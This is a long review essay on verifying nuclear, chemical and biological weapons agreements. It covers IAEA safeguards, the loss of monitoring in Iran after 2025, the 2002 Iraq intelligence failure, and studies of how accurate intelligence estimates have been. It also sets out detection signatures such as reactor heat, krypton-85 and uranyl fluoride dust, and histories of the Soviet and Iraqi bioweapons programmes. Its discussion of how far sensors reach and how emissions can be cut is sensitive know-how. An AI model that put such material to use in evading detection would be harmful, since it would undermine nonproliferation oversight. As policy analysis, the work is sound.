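Most states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check whether they comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well this has worked. The basic arrangement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify the accounts. Inspectors aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these agreements.

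Baker points out that the designers of the safeguards system concentrated on declared sites. States that wanted a bomb instead built secret plants. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so while under comprehensive safeguards, which did not reveal the plants. The IAEA also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the IAEA obtained broader powers through the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states began to adopt in the late 1990s. It requires them to report more sites, such as factories that make centrifuges, and lets inspectors visit those sites at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also investigate suspicious places elsewhere, including by taking environmental samples. But they first need to know where to look, and Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies seem irreplaceable for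 this. The IAEA has no comparably thorough process of its own for finding secret plants.

Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, but this is weak evidence that the system works, because it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under an Additional Protocol, and inspectors there discovered undeclared activities, though not all the details. A system that missed half of all violations would still have an even chance of detecting a single one. The IAEA is slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared material or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

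No non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has acquired a bomb while still a member, although Baker cites a count of seven that pursued one. North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Poor management may partly explain this record. Hymans counts seventeen bomb projects since the 1940s that had a clear commitment from the top leadership. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years. He attributes most of the slowdown to political leaders who interfered with their scientists, and notes that it began when inspections and export controls were still weak. If he is right, outsiders often had time to discover secret programmes because the programmes were badly run, and they would have less time to discover a well-run one.

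### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose knowledge they already have. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily and knew how much enriched uranium the country had declared. On 12 June Iran told them of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. They planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*). The United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

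An agreement in Cairo that September allowed some visits to resume. By November 2025 inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other sites in the capital, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. Iran then declared the agreement void. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, but they had not been able to visit any of the bombed ones.

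The IAEA turned to commercial satellite images of the bombed sites. The images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency could not confirm what the activity was for without visiting the sites. A second war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

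On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent. The material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors also cannot locate another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They cannot say how many centrifuges survive or whether enrichment has stopped. They do not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, although they visited Bushehr in September.

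The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors follow material from one visit to the next. If inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again and explain any difference from the old accounts. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in June 2026 that the stockpile was widely thought to still be near the Isfahan plant. But the agency can no longer conclude that nobody has diverted the declared material. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the November report, stresses that this does not prove anyone has diverted it.

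Iran says normal inspections are impossible as long as the United States threatens further attacks. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

### The Iraqi programme that did not exist

US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in October 2002, when they judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the argument concerned tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy abroad. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them as centrifuge rotors.

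Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed that the tubes were meant for centrifuge rotors. The walls were much thicker than a good rotor needs, and the dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The department still accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both that conclusion and the claim about the tubes.

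The tube purchase should have changed the odds of a centrifuge programme very little. The tubes fitted the rocket better than the centrifuge, so the likelihood ratio was probably below one, making the order weak evidence against such a programme. The estimate also cited purchases of magnets, machine tools and balancing machines, all of which have civilian uses. An analyst who already expects a bomb programme will tend to read each purchase as a sign of one, so these pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

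Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 contributed to the mistaken assessment of 2002. Hymans writes that the earlier discovery left officials in Washington suspecting that Iraq was again hiding something big, and that the fear of being too late next time was a key reason for the invasion. Iraq added to the suspicion because it had previously deceived inspectors and, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, deliberately kept its capabilities unclear to deter Iran. Analysts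 who have just missed a real programme have good reason to accept weaker evidence for the next one, but doing so produces more false positives.

### How accurate intelligence estimates have been

A few famous failures cannot show how often analysts are wrong. In "Misestimation", Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to find out by comparing US estimates of foreign programmes with what those programmes had achieved. Its conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It reconstructed the intelligence work on each state and tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions.

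The United States overestimated nuclear programmes more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly because of policy. Koch's *Weapons grade*, citing a 2010 talk by Montgomery, reports overestimates for nine of sixteen nuclear programmes, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Warnings about North Korea, for instance, became more ominous as its relations with Washington worsened in the early 2000s. Montgomery's main recommendation was to separate intelligence work from policymaking.

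Later evidence has weakened the North Korean example. Koch's article reports that Montgomery considered the American claim of a secret enrichment programme dubious. A few weeks or months later, in 2010, Hecker visited an enrichment hall at Yongbyon. The hall makes the central accusation much more plausible, though it does not prove that every estimate from 2002 was right. With only sixteen states in the sample, one or two such revisions could change the balance between overestimates and the rest.

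*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also disputes the idea that agencies habitually exaggerate. It covers only India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, but it compares three countries' intelligence services and includes only complete assessments written for senior decision-makers. A minority of these assessments were clear overestimates. Some arose when analysts expected an arms race. In 1965, for example, British intelligence claimed that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so.

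The same focus on rivals later produced underestimates. Analysts assumed that India would respond mainly to China and Pakistan, and that it would not use a reactor supplied by Canada for an explosion, although Indian officials had openly said that they did not consider this a violation. In 1969 British intelligence promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but allowed that India might conceal preparations for a mere demonstration. No such warning came before India exploded a device underground in May 1974. India had hardly hidden its facilities, but analysts missed its decision to explode a device. The study also found that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

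The largest set of judgements comes from Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which covers 199 testable American assessments from 1957 to 1966. An assessment counts as correct if it gave an event more than even odds and the event happened in the stated period, or less than even odds and it did not. Close to 80 per cent were correct, but the average conceals a sharp change:

| Period | Testable assessments | Correct | Correct if analysts had always predicted no proliferation |
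|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 64% |

The last column, calculated from the counts in the *Online Appendix*, shows that the early estimates were worse than predicting that no country would seek the bomb. Analysts had wrongly expected several friendly countries, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, to pursue one. Miller concludes that analysts learned from these errors. Better satellites are a less convincing explanation for the later improvement, because the estimates improved most for American allies, while the new Corona satellites mainly photographed nuclear sites elsewhere. Their images of Indian facilities revealed little about India's intentions.

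These results are more encouraging about political forecasting than about finding hidden plants. The 199 judgements come from estimates from only seven years, so many share authors and assumptions. Most of the judgements concern what governments wanted, often in open societies. Judgements about Israel, which was concealing a reactor, became less accurate after 1958.

The studies also disagree partly because they sampled different countries. Montgomery and Mount selected only states thought to have tried to build a bomb, whereas Miller includes the many countries that analysts correctly judged to have no such plans. Neither result measures the chance that an agency will detect a secret programme.

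### Programmes nobody found

The historical record includes only programmes that outsiders eventually learned about. A programme that started, failed and closed in secret would not appear, so the record makes detection look more reliable than it was. It also makes detection look faster, because historians can measure delays only for programmes that have been discovered. False alarms are similarly hard to identify. Iraq's lack of a nuclear weapons programme in 2003 is certain only because an army occupied and searched the country, and few suspected states are searched so thoroughly.

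A completed arsenal is fairly unlikely to have stayed secret. Building a bomb has usually taken years and many people, and most states that succeeded then tested one. Hymans lists Israel and Pakistan as the two that produced working weapons without first testing them, and other governments knew about both programmes beforehand. To remain unknown, a new nuclear state would have to hide its fissile material plant, avoid a test and never use the weapon as a threat. Governments also have a reason to let others know about their weapons, since a weapon nobody suspects doesn't deter anyone.

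Smaller or unfinished projects are harder to detect. Baker mentions small-scale undeclared research in South Korea and Egypt that the IAEA uncovered only later, with the help of the Additional Protocol. Similar work elsewhere could easily have escaped notice.

Governments sometimes disclose a programme for reasons unrelated to detection, and these disclosures offer a partial check on the record. South Africa built six bombs, began dismantling them in July 1990 and announced their existence in March 1993. Soviet satellites had spotted a probable test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, so the announcement was not a complete surprise, but it let inspectors obtain the enrichment plant's historical records, recalculate its daily output and interview staff. The National Academies reports that they could account for South Africa's highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, which is about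 5 per cent of the declared stock and no larger than the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb.

Such an audit is much less conclusive for a large arsenal. Scientists can estimate a graphite reactor's lifetime plutonium output from changes in impurities in the graphite, with an error of perhaps 2 per cent. For the American reactors at Hanford, which reportedly produced 76.4 tons, this error would leave about 1.5 tons uncertain. That is enough for nearly 190 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The National Academies estimates that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of bombs.

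## What sensors can pick up from nuclear plants

Aerial photographs and satellite images often showed a building at a secret nuclear site without revealing what happened inside. Sensors that measure heat, gases or dust could help to reveal this, because making plutonium or enriched uranium releases substances that ordinary factories do not. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed such methods in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016). He judged that they could detect weapons programmes early and deter proliferation, but found that nobody had deployed a robust system. He attributed this to high costs, limited detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the size and behaviour of the signals. He thought research could improve the prospects, but expected long-term verification of nuclear agreements to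 rely on other methods.

### Heat from reactors

Reactors that make plutonium give off a lot of heat. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report for the US Congress, estimates that a reactor making 8 kilograms of plutonium a year gives off about 30 megawatts. The operator has to release this heat into the air or water, where infrared sensors on satellites or high-flying aircraft can detect it even if it warms the surroundings by only a few degrees. The National Academies estimates that a reactor ten times as productive would give off about 250 megawatts, as much as a small city, and considers such a plant practically impossible to hide. In 1986, satellite images showed steam rising from the cooling tower of North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, which confirmed to American analysts that the reactor had started up.

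The heat from a small reactor would be less conspicuous in an industrial area or near a conventional power station, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A reactor also gives off no heat until it runs, so an infrared sensor would have given no warning during the roughly six years Syria spent building its reactor at Al Kibar. But heat can still provide useful warning once a reactor is running, because the fuel has to spend time in the reactor and then cool before anyone can extract its plutonium. At Yongbyon, each load of fuel stays in the reactor for two years or more.

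### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

To extract the plutonium, a reprocessing plant cuts up the used fuel and dissolves it in acid. This releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in the fuel during fission. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not catch it and rain does not wash it out of the air. Its half-life is 10.8 years, so it is still present after the fuel has cooled. The radioactive forms of xenon decay too quickly to last that long.

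*Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) assesses the gas krypton-85 as a tracer of reprocessing. Schoeppner wrote the paper for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms control experts. He cites estimates that all of the krypton-85 in the fuel escapes during a reprocessing plant's normal operation, compared with less than a ten-millionth of the plutonium.

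Since the early Cold War, governments have measured krypton-85 in the air to help estimate other countries' plutonium production. British Canberra aircraft collected air samples high above the Soviet Union, and laboratories tested them for the gas. In the 1980s, independent American scientists made their own estimate of Soviet production from published atmospheric measurements. They subtracted the krypton-85 released by known American production and attributed most of the remainder to the Soviet Union. These methods estimated a country's total output, which is much easier than finding one plant.

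Measurements around known plants give an idea of the range at which krypton-85 can reveal reprocessing:

| Distance from plant | Smallest detectable plutonium output | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | About 80 years | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | About 4 years | Karlsruhe |
| 40 km | 200 g a week | About 1 year | Karlsruhe |
| 60 km | 6,300 g a week | About 10 days | Tokai, Japan |
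| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | About 2 months | Karlsruhe |

The result from Tokai is worse than the one from Karlsruhe, even though the distance to the plant was more than twice as great at Karlsruhe. Schoeppner attributes this to local winds. A sensor 40 kilometres away could therefore detect a plant that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, but only in favourable conditions.

Schoeppner estimated how often detectors would register plutonium separation at two existing plants. If Israel separated 18 kilograms a year at Dimona, a detector in south-western Jordan would register it on about 10 per cent of days. If North Korea separated 8 kilograms every two months at Yongbyon, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would register gas from about 15 per cent of the days on which the plant released it. Detectors outside North Korea would be unlikely to register anything. In the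 1990s, Russian intelligence installed CIA equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, and specialists assume that it measured krypton-85. Schoeppner considers two or three well-placed stations sufficient to check that a known plant has shut down.

Finding an unknown plant is much harder because of the krypton-85 already in the air. Reprocessing plants have been adding to it since 1944, and it disappears only through radioactive decay. The total levelled off in about 2005, but the gas from a small plant still becomes indistinguishable from this background within a few hundred kilometres. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban measures radioactive xenon, which has little background in most places, so its stations can be 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart. Krypton stations would have to be about 300 kilometres apart, and Schoeppner concludes that a network covering a large region would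 cost too much.

He proposes collecting air at random places instead. The chance of success depends on the area over which the plant's gas stands out from the background:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − plume area / search area)^number of samples

Suppose a plant separates 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month. Schoeppner assumes this releases at least 128 terabecquerels of krypton-85 (128 trillion radioactive decays per second), the amount left after a year of cooling in fuel from a heavy-water reactor designed to make plutonium. The detectable plume covers about 23,000 square kilometres on average. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China, the formula requires about 1,000 samples over the month, or 33 a day, for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Schoeppner's own estimate, which allows for moderate fluctuations in the background, is about 50 a day.

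A slower plant is harder to find, even though there is more time to search for it. If the plant took a year to separate the same amount, the search could last 12 times as long, but the average plume would be 27 times smaller, at about 850 square kilometres. Schoeppner estimates that searchers would need about 150 samples a day for a 90 per cent chance of finding such a plant, and that 50 a day would give them an even chance.

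North Korea is small enough to cover with two or three samples a day, but Schoeppner considered krypton sampling virtually useless in Europe, where French and British plants caused large fluctuations in the background. If all reprocessing stopped, the background would decay, and after 30 years searchers would need about a tenth as many samples. The range of a krypton detector therefore depends partly on whether governments continue civilian reprocessing.

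### Uranium dust from conversion plants

A state that chooses uranium for its bombs can do without a reactor, so neither its heat nor krypton-85 would give the programme away. But centrifuges need uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which a conversion plant makes from uranium ore concentrate. When some of this gas leaks, it reacts with water vapour in the air:

UF₆ + 2H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4HF

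In a 2018 MIT News interview, *Explained*, Kemp said that one product, hydrogen fluoride (HF), reacts with soil, buildings and trees so quickly that no sensor could detect it at a useful distance. The other, uranyl fluoride (UO₂F₂), is a fine dust that does not occur naturally. A sensor would have to recognise this compound, because uranium itself is everywhere. Ordinary rock contains nearly two parts per million of uranium, and wind carries dust from the rock into the air. The uranium in a conversion plant has the same mix of isotopes as this natural uranium.

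Kemp doubted that a centrifuge plant could be found by its own leaks, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and very little gas escapes. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008), he proposed looking instead for the conversion plant that supplies its uranium hexafluoride. He modelled a conversion plant large enough to support producing 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year and assumed that it leaked about 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride a day. He used weather data from January 2003 to simulate how the resulting dust would spread from an airport in Texas.

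At 200 to 300 kilometres from the conversion plant, uranyl fluoride made up about one part per billion of the solid particles in typical city air. Several laboratory methods can measure other substances at that concentration, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride. His result assumed that the leak rate was realistic and that no other conversion plant in the region produced the same dust.

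The assumed leak rate came from an American plant of the 1960s, and Kemp later found that modern plants leak far less. In *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (2010), he collected measurements from three of them:

| Conversion plant | Uranium released per tonne processed | Compared with the 2008 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s plant, assumed in 2008 | 240 g | — |
| Honeywell, United States | 16.45 g | 15 times less |
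| Port Hope, Canada | 3.65 g | 66 times less |
| Pierrelatte, France | 0.11 g | About 2,200 times less |

The French plant's figure is low partly because it carries out only the last step of conversion. The Honeywell plant is probably the fairest comparison for a secret project, since Kemp calls it notoriously leaky and thinks it might resemble a plant in a developing country. If the model's leak were as small as Honeywell's, the share of uranyl fluoride at 200 to 300 kilometres would fall to about 0.07 parts per billion. Many of the laboratory methods can't measure a share that small, so the range in the 2008 model now looks optimistic.

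### How centrifuges made enrichment harder to detect

Plants that produce the same amount of enriched uranium can leave very different traces, depending on the method they use. The first five nuclear-weapon states initially used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily. Each stage enriches the uranium only slightly, and the Office of Technology Assessment estimates that reaching weapons grade takes perhaps 3,000 stages, compared with about 60 for centrifuges.

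The separative work unit (SWU) makes it possible to compare the two methods. It measures the effort needed to split uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream:

separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 4,800 separative work units. Kemp's 2008 paper gives a range of 3,500 to 7,000, because a plant with plenty of natural uranium needs less work if it leaves more uranium-235 in the waste. The common rough figure of 5,000 units for one weapon is therefore reasonable.

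Commonly quoted figures for electricity use are 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit for gaseous diffusion and 50 for centrifuges. If a plant does 5,000 units of work evenly over the 8,760 hours of a year, its average power is:

- Gaseous diffusion: 5,000 × 2,500 / 8,760 = about 1,400 kilowatts, or 1.4 megawatts
- Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 / 8,760 = about 29 kilowatts

The centrifuge result agrees well with the National Academies' estimate that a plant making ten times as much would use about 10,000 centrifuges and 300 kilowatts, similar to the power use of many large commercial buildings. The diffusion result is less certain because it uses a figure for large industrial plants, and a small one would probably be less efficient. Even so, 1.4 megawatts is only about a twentieth of the heat from a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Diffusion plants were easy to find largely because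 governments built them on an enormous scale.

The switch to centrifuges cut the electricity needed for the same product by a factor of about 50. A demand of 29 kilowatts is hard to pick out among ordinary industrial customers. Centrifuges also run on high-frequency current, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the equipment that converts the mains supply sends a subtle but distinctive signal back into the power line. The office does not say how far away anyone could measure it.

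Uranium emissions also fell. In measurements from the Capenhurst site in England, included in Kemp's 2010 paper, centrifuges in a plant dating from 1982 released about 0.021 grams of uranium for every 1,000 units of separative work. Those in a plant opened in 1997 released 0.00072 grams, about 29 times less. Better centrifuges are part of the reason, but the plants also differ in how they heat the uranium and clean the air. A signature can therefore weaken even when the basic method stays the same.

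At the average rate for the whole site, an enrichment plant doing 5,000 units of separative work would release less than a tenth of a gram of uranium a year. The conversion plant in Kemp's model, which processes 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year, would release about 46 grams if it were as clean as Port Hope. The difference supports his choice of conversion plants as the better target, despite the problems with his estimate of their range.

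A 1999 study for the IAEA reached a similar conclusion about centrifuges. According to the National Academies, the study estimated that a plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even if the plant released 1 gram, 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East could detect it in only a tiny fraction of a million-square-kilometre area. The same number of stations would have a high chance of detecting a small reprocessing plant at any likely site in that area.

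### What detection research has added since 1991

The greatest advance has been swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe equipment, walls and other surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Even well-filtered equipment releases tiny particles of uranium and plutonium, which settle nearby. Laboratories sort the atoms in these particles by mass to determine how enriched the uranium is. They can analyse the whole sample together or individual particles. Analysing individual particles costs more, but it can detect a few particles of weapons-grade uranium that an average over the whole sample could hide.

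IAEA inspectors first used environmental sampling in Iraq after the Gulf War. Their first eight inspections in 1991 produced 464 samples of dust, soil, plants, building materials and other non-nuclear substances. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, laboratories found uranium with so little uranium-235 left that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. This evidence helped force Iraqi officials to admit to their electromagnetic separation programme.

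The IAEA believed that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, because some of the work took place beside facilities that inspectors already visited. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere if it had expected such sampling, although this would have made the programme more expensive and difficult.

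Inspectors later found plutonium particles at North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant. Kips, Crowhurst and colleagues write in *Characterization of Uranium Oxyfluoride Particles for Nuclear Safeguards* that safeguards at enrichment plants now depend largely on swipe samples. The particles they describe are uranyl fluoride, the same compound Kemp wants to detect in the air.

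Such sensitive methods can also mislead inspectors. In Iraq, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently left particles from his own workplace at several sites, and inspectors collected them without knowing where they came from. Samples also contained fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident, and one building's concrete contained almost enough natural uranium to qualify as ore. A single suspicious particle therefore justifies more sampling and questions, but does not prove that there is a weapons programme.

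Detection research has made secret nuclear work easier to find at sites that inspectors can enter. The National Academies considers environmental samples from on-site inspections highly effective at revealing significant undeclared enrichment or reprocessing. The gains have been much smaller at unknown sites. Krypton-85 was a better clue in the 1950s, when there was less of it in the air, and the centrifuge plants that have since spread give off much less evidence than older enrichment plants did.

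New instruments may restore some of the lost ability to detect plants. Detectors that trap and count individual krypton atoms would need only one or two litres of air instead of about 200, so small drones could collect the samples. But the krypton-85 already in the atmosphere would still limit how far away a small plant could be detected.

Searching wide areas is expensive mainly because it takes so many samples. A plume follows the changing wind and may be brief, so a network needs many stations that collect air frequently, and a laboratory has to check the samples. *Screening of Potential Sites for Undeclared Nuclear Facilities in Environmental Monitoring* (2001), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, warns of "exorbitant costs" for large areas. Even in Iraq, where the IAEA had access to the whole country, it found permanent air-monitoring stations too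 expensive. Instead, it sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 places along rivers every two years. Rivers concentrate material from a large area, and inspectors can follow a positive result upstream, but a small plant can easily limit what it discharges into them.

The IAEA can legally use wide-area sampling in states with an Additional Protocol if its board approves. The 1999 study suggests that this sampling could detect reprocessing in a limited region. The National Academies judged in 2005 that no one could reliably search large areas for centrifuges at a reasonable cost.

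Kemp proposes a cheap, solar-powered box with a fan that blows air over a sensor for uranyl fluoride. Inspectors could place many of these boxes around a country and use weather records to trace a positive result back towards its source. The sensor would have to be extremely sensitive, and in 2018 he was still looking for colleagues to help him develop it. A state that expects monitoring can also reduce its emissions, which is one reason he does not expect environmental sensors to be enough in the long run. If the boxes work, Kemp hopes only that they could narrow the search to a few buildings or city blocks, and inspectors would then need the government's permission to go inside.

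## How secret biological and chemical programmes were found or missed

A biological weapons programme has no equivalent of a reactor's heat or the krypton-85 from a reprocessing plant. Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, a report for the US National Defense University, set out how disease-causing organisms differ from fissile material:

| | Fissile material | Disease-causing organisms |
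|---|---|---|
| Origin | Does not exist in nature | Mostly found in nature |
| Cost | Difficult and costly to produce | Cheap and easy to produce |
| Accounting | Inspectors can track quantities | Unreliable, because organisms reproduce |
| Detection at a distance | Possible from radiation | Impossible with the technology of 2008 |
| Location | A limited number of military sites | Many kinds of laboratory and factory |
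| Civilian uses | Few | Many, in medicine and industry |

Radiation is a weaker clue than the table implies, because a sensor usually has to be close to the material to detect it. A more important difference is in accounting, because the IAEA can ask whether 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but inspectors have no comparable threshold for bacteria, since a tiny sample can grow into a large stock.

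Few features of a weapons laboratory are visible from outside, and even a visitor who gets inside may also struggle to tell its purpose. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, published in *Frontiers in Political Science*, points out that the equipment used to make biological weapons also produces medicines, dairy products and alcoholic drinks.

A permitted project and a forbidden one sometimes differ only in intent. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on defences against them. A defensive laboratory may keep dangerous organisms and test how they spread through the air, just as an offensive one would. According to Moodie and colleagues, analysts traditionally expected recognisable signs only in the later stages of a programme, such as production, storage and military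 training.

Chemical weapons are somewhat easier to detect than biological ones, because an army needs large amounts of them and therefore large factories, although many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required its members to declare relevant plants and admit inspectors, while the biological treaty has no inspectors. UNMOVIC, a United Nations inspection body, estimated that Iraq's biological programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for its chemical one.

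### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had the largest known biological weapons programme, and expanded it while helping to found the treaty that banned it. Its leaders ordered a major modernisation in 1971, signed the treaty in 1972 and created Biopreparat as a civilian cover in 1973. Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 employees. Biopreparat ran just under 40 of these facilities, many of which also made real veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad.

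Many of these details come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. The CIA and the US Department of Defense thought he exaggerated how much the programme could produce, but later visits to its factories revealed very large capacities.

Few employees could have exposed the programme's full purpose. Scientists who passed the early security checks learned only that their research would help defend the country against an American attack. Those cleared to the next level learned that the work was offensive, but almost nobody knew everything their own institute was doing. Many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Despite the size of the staff, no senior insider defected until 1989.

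Western governments had some evidence, from captured German files and 1957 aerial images, of a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. But US intelligence analysts declined to call it a biological test site in a 1965 report, partly because it was not laid out like American proving grounds and lacked a sophisticated airstrip. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still calling the island a "candidate" site in 1986.

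A much clearer sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter. Dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants. The most important was a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the patients. The patients' symptoms did not match anthrax caught by eating infected meat or touching it with a cut hand. The informants also reported that several reservists who had been inside the compound had died of anthrax of the lungs, and that workers had later laid new asphalt over parts of the compound.

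The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Anthrax from meat usually affects the gut or skin, so a cluster of lung infections next to a military laboratory should have made an accident seem considerably more likely. The US government publicly questioned the Soviet explanation in 1982, but outside scientists remained divided, and some prominent ones found it plausible. An American team settled the question after visiting the city in 1992, using data that had existed since 1979 but that outsiders had been unable to collect. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

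Even the Sverdlovsk accident did not reveal the scale of the programme. American reports in the 1980s claimed that at least seven military facilities were involved and that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically modify disease-causing organisms. Both claims were broadly right. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, recalled that such estimates never had much credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times". For instance, the 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency booklet correctly attributed the Sverdlovsk deaths to a military institute but claimed that an explosion had released 10 kilograms of anthrax, about a hundred times Smithson's figure.

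British and American officials also tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the United Kingdom and proved them wrong. Soviet leaders responded by inviting foreign experts to selected sites, where staff had memorised cover stories and hidden incriminating equipment. The visitors still noticed test chambers, reinforced buildings and far more safety equipment than the declared work required.

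In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Alibek defected later that year. One American scientist dismissed his account of genetically modified weapons as "sheer fantasy", and US officials began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the interviews. Another Soviet scientist, Serguei Popov, said that intelligence officials first questioned him eight years after he reached the United States.

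Detection worked better than this history of disbelief suggests. Moodie and colleagues note that the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty more than a decade before Yeltsin confirmed it, although the programme's size surprised US officials. They had recognised the violation but could not prove it, locate most of the sites or persuade many other governments.

### How inspectors caught Iraq

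Iraq's biological programme was much smaller, employing about 500 people by Smithson's estimate. It restarted in 1983 after an unsuccessful effort in the 1970s. By January 1991, just before the Gulf War, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

The CIA had warned just before the war that Iraq possessed such weapons, so its overall judgement was right. Its knowledge of individual sites was much worse. Analysts had looked for fences, guard towers, air defences and unusually powerful ventilation. Smithson uses the list of suspected and bombed sites to check how well this worked:

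| Site | Role in the biological programme | View before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak | Research, production and filling | Correctly identified |
| Al Taji | Production | Correctly identified |
| Al Muthanna | Research, testing and filling | Known only as a chemical weapons site |
| Al Hakam | Main production site | Missed |
| Al Daura | Production at a vaccine plant | Known, but not as a weapons site |
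| Al Kindi | Not a weapons production site | Wrongly identified |
| Al Latifayah | Not a production site | Wrongly identified |
| Abu Ghraib milk plant | None | Wrongly suspected and destroyed |

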